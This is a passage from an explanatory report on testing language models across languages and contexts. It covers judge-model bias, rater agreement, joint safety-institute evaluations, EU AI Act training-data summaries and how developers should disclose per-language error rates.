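Model A has the best average score, B has the best score in its worst language, and C has the lowest error ratio. C is also the least accurate in every language, so no group of speakers would be better off with it. An error ratio shows how unevenly a model performs across languages, but developers should read it alongside absolute accuracy. A company that mainly serves Tamil speakers should choose B, even though A has a higher average.

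Developers should report the score for the worst context separately, but with small samples that score can be misleadingly low. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% in all 100 contexts and the developer asks 60 questions in each. The lowest of the 100 scores would typically be about 73%, just by chance. Before reporting a worst context, a developer should retest the lowest few with new questions and use the second result.

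Checking whether a model gives the same answer in different languages helps developers distinguish facts it never learned from facts it can't retrieve in one language. High agreement is desirable only for questions that have the same correct answer everywhere.

Accuracy scores also don't show what a model does when it fails to answer correctly. Two models might each answer 80% of questions correctly, but one gets the other 20% wrong, while the second gets 5% wrong and answers "I don't know" to 15%. The second is much safer for medical questions. A test should therefore count wrong answers, "I don't know" answers and refusals separately, and also separate refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones.

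Scorers also need a separate category for nonsensical replies. In the joint test, models sometimes gave meaningless replies to harmful requests in Telugu. Such replies are harmless, but counting them as refusals would credit the model with a safeguard it may not have. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the test for cases like this, and Vij and colleagues suggest adding separate labels for invented content, off-topic replies and mixed languages.

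### Letting a model judge the answers

A program can score multiple-choice answers, but grading open-ended answers requires reading them. Developers often give this job to another language model, which is fast and cheap but may have the same weaknesses as the model it grades.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as judges, including GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 and two models trained for judging. Each judge saw a correct and a wrong answer to 11,478 exam questions, in English and 14 professional translations, and had to say which answer was better. The judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than chance. The gap between languages was largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics, and smallest in mathematics and engineering.

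They then gave the judges one answer in English and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges still favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results were mixed. Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while a judge trained on several languages almost always favoured the other language.

Judges tended to prefer the answer they found more predictable, and English is more predictable to them, but this does not fully explain why they favour English. The correlation was weak (about 0.3 to 0.4), and language still made a difference when predictability was equal, most clearly for languages with little available text, such as Yoruba.

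The experiment can't fully separate judging ability from knowledge. The judges had no answer key, so a judge that couldn't answer a Yoruba economics question itself could only guess. A judge given a list of what a good answer must contain would probably do better. The judges also had to reply with a single digit, and reasoning first might have improved their choices. But developers who compare free-text answers without a key do so under much the same conditions as Zhou and colleagues' judges.

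A judge that misses more errors in the weaker language can make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in English and 70% in Swahili. If the judge accepts every right answer, plus 10% of the wrong English answers and 50% of the wrong Swahili ones, the measured scores will be 91% and 85%, a gap of 6 points instead of 20.

In practice, judges are sometimes too lenient. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with the human verdict on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, a response opened with a warning but still gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. The judge did worse in Japanese than in Telugu, even though far more text exists in Japanese. In *HealMed*, agreement between a judge and doctors was also close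 to zero in Japanese. A developer can't assume that a judge is reliable in a language because models perform well in it.

### When to use native-speaking raters

Developers need native speakers to score open answers about local customs or institutions, and to judge tone and subtle harm. Fixed answers can be scored without native speakers, though they should still check the question and its translation. For medicine and law, raters need to know the subject as well as the language. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about dangerous science and recommends validating a model judge separately in every language before relying on it.

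People need to rate only a sample of the answers for such a check. If native speakers rate 200 randomly chosen answers and the judge disagrees with them on 15%, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 10% and 20%. The developer can then improve the judge's instructions or have people rate more of the answers in that language.

Raters make mistakes too, so at least two should rate the same sample independently. The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading. If both raters accept 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure, corrects for this:

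$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here the first *p* is the observed agreement and the second is the agreement expected by chance. Raters who agree on 90% of answers in this example have a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low kappa usually means the instructions are unclear or the question has no agreed answer. A third rater can settle individual cases, but if disagreement is common in one language, the developer should report the disagreement alongside the score.

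Raters should also work without seeing the model judge's verdict, which might influence them. Participants asked for this change after the institutes' test in ten languages. In the next test, which covered AI agents, the organisers kept the verdicts out of the main rating sheets (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

### What companies and governments test now

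Most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, according to a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum. AILuminate, a widely used benchmark, covered English, French and Chinese, with plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Tests for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are mostly in English. The brief makes good recommendations, but it does not say which companies follow them.

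At a summit in India in February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and several Indian developers, including Sarvam AI, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*. One commitment is to strengthen testing across languages, cultures and uses. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* adds that the companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages.

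The commitments are voluntary, and Bhatia and colleagues warn that they could become a box-checking exercise. As of early December 2026, no signatory appears to have published a report on how it has carried out the multilingual commitment. Some companies test many languages, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's results for Indian languages show, but OpenAI's IndQA and some of Anthropic's tests predate the summit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nasscom Plans Benchmark for AI Models in Indian Languages* reports that Nasscom, an Indian industry association, is also preparing a benchmark, but it's unclear whether this is related to the commitments.

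Governments have tested models together through an international network of AI safety institutes. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found three published exercises, none later than July 2025. For the second, led by Singapore, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including French and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaks* (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

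Human raters found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptability was usually slightly lower in other languages than in English. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, with only about 50% of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, however, English was about 8 points behind the best other language for one model and 14 points behind for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. Vij and colleagues call the results indicative because they come from a single run with few raters per language.

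The third exercise tested AI agents in nine languages on tasks that involved fraud or leaks of private information. On average, agents using one model behaved safely in only 46% of tasks, and agents using the other in only 23%. Agents were slightly safer in English overall, but only because of the first model. Judges disagreed with human raters much more often than in the earlier test, on 15% to 36% of tasks for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other. They disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

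Seah and colleagues gave each model 156 tasks per language, which they acknowledge is too few for firm statistics. If the languages are treated as separate samples, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. Translation caused another problem. An agent's tools are programs, so when a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and this would look like a weakness of the model in that language.

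The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and rated answers in Swahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. They argue that contributing to a test is different from controlling one. Kenya's institute might depend on others for access and computing power if it wanted to repeat the Swahili test on a new model.

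### Whether full coverage is affordable

Developers cannot test every context. Testing five domains in 7,000 languages, with 680 questions per domain in each language, would require nearly 24 million questions. Many of those languages have hardly any doctors or lawyers who could write the questions.

Testing only the contexts that a product serves costs much less. If a question takes 15 minutes to write and check, at $30 an hour, the 68,000 questions for 100 contexts would cost about $510,000, and the 20,200 from the ranked plan about $150,000. Generating 68,000 answers would add only $680, at 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens. These prices are assumptions, and doctors and lawyers would charge more. Rating open answers costs extra every time, but developers can reuse the questions for many versions of a model. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford this.

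A small company that builds a Tamil health service on someone else's model can't spend as much, but it doesn't need to test 100 contexts. A few hundred questions in one context would cover most of what it does.

For the smallest languages, the shortage of experts limits testing more than money does. If only a few doctors write Tigrinya well and have time to help, five developers shouldn't each ask them for a separate test. The Frontier Model Forum expects a growing need for shared test infrastructure with restricted access, and suggests government institutes as partners because they know local experts. Sixty good questions in Tigrinya, which every developer could test their models on without seeing, would be enough to detect a drop from 90% correct in English to 70% in Tigrinya.

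## What developers should disclose

A developer that has tested its model in 100 user contexts knows where the model is weak, but the people who choose the model, build on it or ask it questions usually don't. A good disclosure gives each of them enough information to decide without guessing.

A company in Kano, Nigeria, that wants a cheap model to answer customers in Hausa needs to compare models by their error rates in Hausa, measured on the exact model and settings it would pay for. A list of supported languages isn't enough. Google's page for the open-weight model Gemma 4 advertises "out-of-the-box support" for over 35 languages and pretraining on over 140, so there are roughly a hundred languages that Gemma was trained on but that Google doesn't promise it works in. Scores relative to English aren't enough either, because the company can't convert them into errors per 100 customers without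 the English score. It also needs to know how many tokens Hausa takes, since that affects the price.

A hospital in Salem has the harder task of deciding which questions a chatbot may answer alone, which answers a nurse must check, and which questions the chatbot should decline. It needs error rates in Tamil for each kind of question. It also needs to know how many of the errors were dangerous, whether the test covered Indian medicines, who judged the answers, and when the test was done, because the developer may have changed the model since then.

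A parent with a feverish child only has to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first. Few parents in that position will read a system card, so a short notice in Tamil, shown while they are deciding, would help them more than any table in the card.

Readers need to know what nobody has tested. If a results table leaves out Hausa, readers can't tell whether the developer never tested it or tested it and disliked the result. Information about training text is most useful where there are no test results. Someone who finds no score for law in Odia could make a rough guess at the model's reliability from the amount of Odia text and Indian legal text in the corpus.

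### Data statements and model cards

Researchers asked for most of this before chatbots became common. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements*, short descriptions to accompany every collection of text used in language technology. A data statement records why the compilers chose the texts, who wrote them, who labelled them and which variety of the language they are in. Listing the language as "English" is not enough, because a system trained on American newspapers may do badly on Nigerian English.

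In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents published with a trained model. A card states what the model is for, what it is not for, and how well it works for different groups of people. They also wanted results for combinations of groups, which for a chatbot would mean a score for medicine in Tamil as well as separate scores for medicine and Tamil.

Developers often call their documentation a model card without including the recommended content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 44.2% of models had a card, and the documentation rarely followed the established guidelines. Some cards are good examples, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4o, which reported tests in Amharic, Hausa,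 Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. OpenAI developed these tests with outside researchers and language facilitators.

### What the large developers publish

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train new general-purpose models. The form includes a field for languages. In Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemma 4, that field reads "a breadth of languages, including EU official languages, representative of the internet in general".

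Taken literally, that would be a strong claim. Takase and Honda estimate that the training text for the previous model, Gemma 3, had a much larger share of English than the web does. Either Google changed the mixture a great deal between the two models, or it is using "representative" loosely. In the next field, which is for regional and demographic characteristics, Google lists web documents, code, images, audio and video but doesn't mention any place.

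OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the training data as multilingual. DeepSeek reports its V4 models' results on a multilingual test of school mathematics as a single average rather than by language. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that "Output quality varies by language", but this is true of every language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose one. Anthropic's developer page is much more useful because it gives scores for 14 languages besides English. For any other language, Anthropic advises developers to run their own tests. That is sound advice, but every company that wants to use Hausa would have to repeat a test that Anthropic could run once.

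Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade the training summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. The last column of this table gives their grades, from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

| Developer | Published information on languages, places and subjects | Grades (transparency, usefulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Exam scores in 14 languages relative to English, silent on place and subject; one average for Indian exams | C, D+ (Claude Opus 5) |
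| OpenAI | Training data "multilingual"; a separate test on India, with ten subjects and 11 languages plus Hinglish | C+, D+ (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | Number of languages in Gemma 4's pretraining; training summary silent on each language's share and on regions | C+, C (Gemma 4) |
| Meta | Share of non-English text for an older model, Llama 3 (about 8%) | C, D+ (Muse Spark) |
| DeepSeek | One average for school mathematics across languages; separate tests in Chinese | D+, D+ (DeepSeek-V4) |

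Readers can't use this table to decide which model to trust with a medical question in Tamil, because developers publish different information about different models, and most of the scores are for exams rather than the work a hospital or shop would give the model.

Blankvoort and colleagues designed the grades mainly for people who want to enforce copyright or data protection rights. The grades cover only training data, so a developer could earn an A+ without publishing any test scores. Some of the criticism is still relevant to languages. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) found that Anthropic describes relevant characteristics of the data "either at a high level or not at all" and names no dataset except Common Crawl. Someone who knew the datasets could look up which languages they contain.

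Developers of open models get the best grades. The summary for Apertus 1.5 by the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) got a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. It reports pretraining data in more than 1,000 languages, but this doesn't make Apertus reliable in all of them. FineWeb2 showed that a corpus can contain little more than a Bible and some Wikipedia pages in a given language.

Specific warnings are more helpful than general ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* states that a live translation model's language detection can struggle with "non-native accents, similar languages, or rapid language switches". A clinic whose patients mix Tamil and English would know from this what to test first, but it would still have to find out for itself whether the problem affects one conversation in five or one in 500.

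### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the training summaries, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets their format. The Commission says the summaries are meant partly to help companies building on a model assess how diverse its data is, and then take steps to respect linguistic and cultural diversity.

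The form requires too little detail to achieve this. Developers must describe the languages in the data, "focusing in particular on EU official languages", but need to mention regional characteristics only if the information is readily available and relevant. They give the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Commission does not ask for the exact mixture.

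Suppose two developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. One corpus is 0.01% Tamil and the other is 1% Tamil, so the first model learns from 1.5 billion tokens of Tamil and the second from 150 billion. On the form, both developers would tick "more than 10 trillion tokens" and list Tamil among the languages, so their entries could be identical. The form also has no field for test results in any language.

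Other parts of it could reveal more. Developers that crawl the web themselves must list the top 10% of the sites they used, ranked by amount of content (smaller companies may list fewer). An outsider could use this list to count the Indian health sites or Nigerian newspapers, though most small sites in small languages would fall below the cutoff. Developers must also name the large public datasets they used. Common Crawl publishes each language's share of its crawls, so anyone who knew the date of the crawl a developer used could look up the language mix before filtering.

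Developers have left much of this out. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026), no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. The summaries were also very hard to find.

Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, but the lab's latest count is 80. The lab also counts 46 models for which it believes the law requires a summary but could find none. One of these is the base version of Cohere's Tiny Aya. Salamanca and colleagues published Tiny Aya's results across dozens of languages, which most people choosing a model would find far more useful than the missing summary. Compliance with this rule is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer has disclosed about languages.

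These are the main dates as the law stands in December 2026:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Training summary, models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Training summary, older models | 2 August 2027 |
| Data rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Data rules for high-risk products under Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

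A developer that breaks the summary rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The data rules for high-risk systems come closer to addressing differences between locales. Article 10(4) requires datasets to reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which a system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. A developer that trained and tested a hiring system only on applications from Ireland would be unlikely to meet this standard for use in Romania. The Act also requires developers to give organisations that use a high-risk system instructions that state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.

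These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 10(4) unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July as the day the change took effect, less than a week before the rules for the listed uses would have started. Systems already on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

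The same law lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. A company could use such data to check whether speakers from a minority get worse answers. For general-purpose models, however, the provision expressly creates no duty to look for these biases.

A general chatbot that a parent asks about paracetamol probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because its developer does not offer it as a medical device. But the developer must still publish a training summary for the underlying model if it offers that model in the EU.

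California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources, their size and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. The required items do not include languages or regions.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Some of developers' reasons for publishing so little are good. The mixture of training text is a trade secret that can take many expensive experiments to find. The Commission accepts this, so it leaves the mixture out of its form.

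Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold test scores. Any competitor can measure a model's accuracy in Hausa by paying for access, so withholding the score hides it only from people who can't afford to run the test. Developers could also publish the amount of training text in each language, rounded to the nearest power of ten. That would tell a company in Chennai whether the model had seen 1 billion tokens of Tamil or 100 billion, while revealing very little to competitors about how the developer filtered or repeated the text. For open-weight models, outsiders can often already estimate each language's share of the training data with Takase and Honda's method.

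Disclosure may also invite lawsuits. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* raises the possibility that the EU's form will expose developers to legal claims by requiring them to publish the categories and sources of their data. A list of languages, with the amount of data in each, would give a copyright lawyer much less evidence than a list of websites, although a published gap in accuracy could conceivably be used in a consumer or discrimination case.

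Publishing a model's weak spots could help people misuse it. If a developer reported that its model gives harmful help five times as often in Swahili as in English, attackers would know which language to try. They could also discover this themselves by sending 100 requests in each of 50 languages, which would cost about $50 at 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens. But most people who misuse a chatbot won't test it systematically, so publishing the result before fixing the problem would probably do some harm.

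Software companies often report a security flaw at once to the people who can fix or contain it, and tell the public after a repair or a fixed delay. A developer could likewise report a refusal gap immediately to government institutes and outside evaluators, and publish it later. This is a reason to delay results on dangerous requests but not results on accuracy, because learning that a model often gets legal questions in Odia wrong would help a lawyer in Odisha a lot and an attacker hardly at all.

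A harder objection to answer is that a number can mislead more than silence does. A score of 85% looks exact even if it comes from 60 questions. Developers can deal with part of this by publishing an interval. If a share *p* of *n* answers is correct, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

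A model that answers 51 of 60 questions correctly scores 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 92%. If developers disclose the interval, readers are less likely to choose this model over one that scored 83% because of the two-point difference alone.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in the choice of test questions. It doesn't account for bad translations, a lenient judge or questions unlike those that people ask, and for a small language these errors can easily be larger. A developer should therefore also say where the questions came from, who checked them and how the model was set up. Anthropic discloses some of this when it states that it ran its models at maximum effort and left out unanswered questions.

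Published scores also influence what developers work on. If every company reports scores for the same 14 languages, models will improve in those languages and may not improve in others. Requiring developers to list the languages they have not tested would not fully solve this problem, but it would help because people would notice which languages were left out.

### An example disclosure

This disclosure is for an invented product, a chatbot for parents in Tamil Nadu that a small company has built on another developer's model. All the figures are invented too.

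| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Child health chatbot, version 2.3 |
| Date of test | 9 to 20 November 2026, on the version that parents use |
| Next test | May 2027, or before any change to the underlying model |
| Intended use | Questions about common illnesses and medicines for children under 12 in Tamil Nadu, in English or in Tamil script |
| Questions | General ones translated from English and checked by a doctor; local ones written by doctors in Tamil Nadu |
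| Judges | Two paediatricians working separately, who agreed on 94% of the Tamil answers (kappa 0.70) |
| Known failures | Given only a brand name, confuses drops with syrup (9 of 200 questions); names clinics that have closed (6 of 200) |
| Training text | Amount of Tamil unknown, because the underlying model's developer does not publish it |

The error rates go in a separate table, with one row for each context:

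| Context | Status | Questions | Wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medical facts, English | Supported | 340 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| General medical facts, Tamil | Supported | 340 | 10% | 7% to 14% |
| Dose worked out from the strength on the label, Tamil | Supported | 200 | 0% | 0% to 2% |
| Local brands and clinics, Tamil | Tested, not supported | 200 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
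| General medical facts, Tamil in Latin letters | Tested, not supported | 60 | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| Sri Lankan Tamil; pregnancy; questions sent as photos | Not tested | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

The company found no errors in 200 dose calculations, but the true error rate could still be almost 2%. That matters if thousands of parents use the chatbot, so the company should keep testing this context even though it scored best. A hospital might use the same table to decide that a nurse should check general answers in Tamil.

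When a developer labels a use "tested, not supported", the product has to handle that use differently. When a parent asks about a local brand, this chatbot should send them to a pharmacist, because its answers about those brands are wrong more than a fifth of the time. It could ask someone who types Tamil in Latin letters to switch to Tamil script.

Parents will never see either table. They need the notice in Tamil when they ask about a dose, rather than on a page of terms they accepted months earlier. In English, it would read:

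> Type in the strength printed on the bottle, for example 120 mg in 5 ml. Drops can be much stronger than syrup. If you can't find the strength, ask a pharmacist before you give the medicine.

The chatbot should not calculate a dose until the parent has entered the strength.
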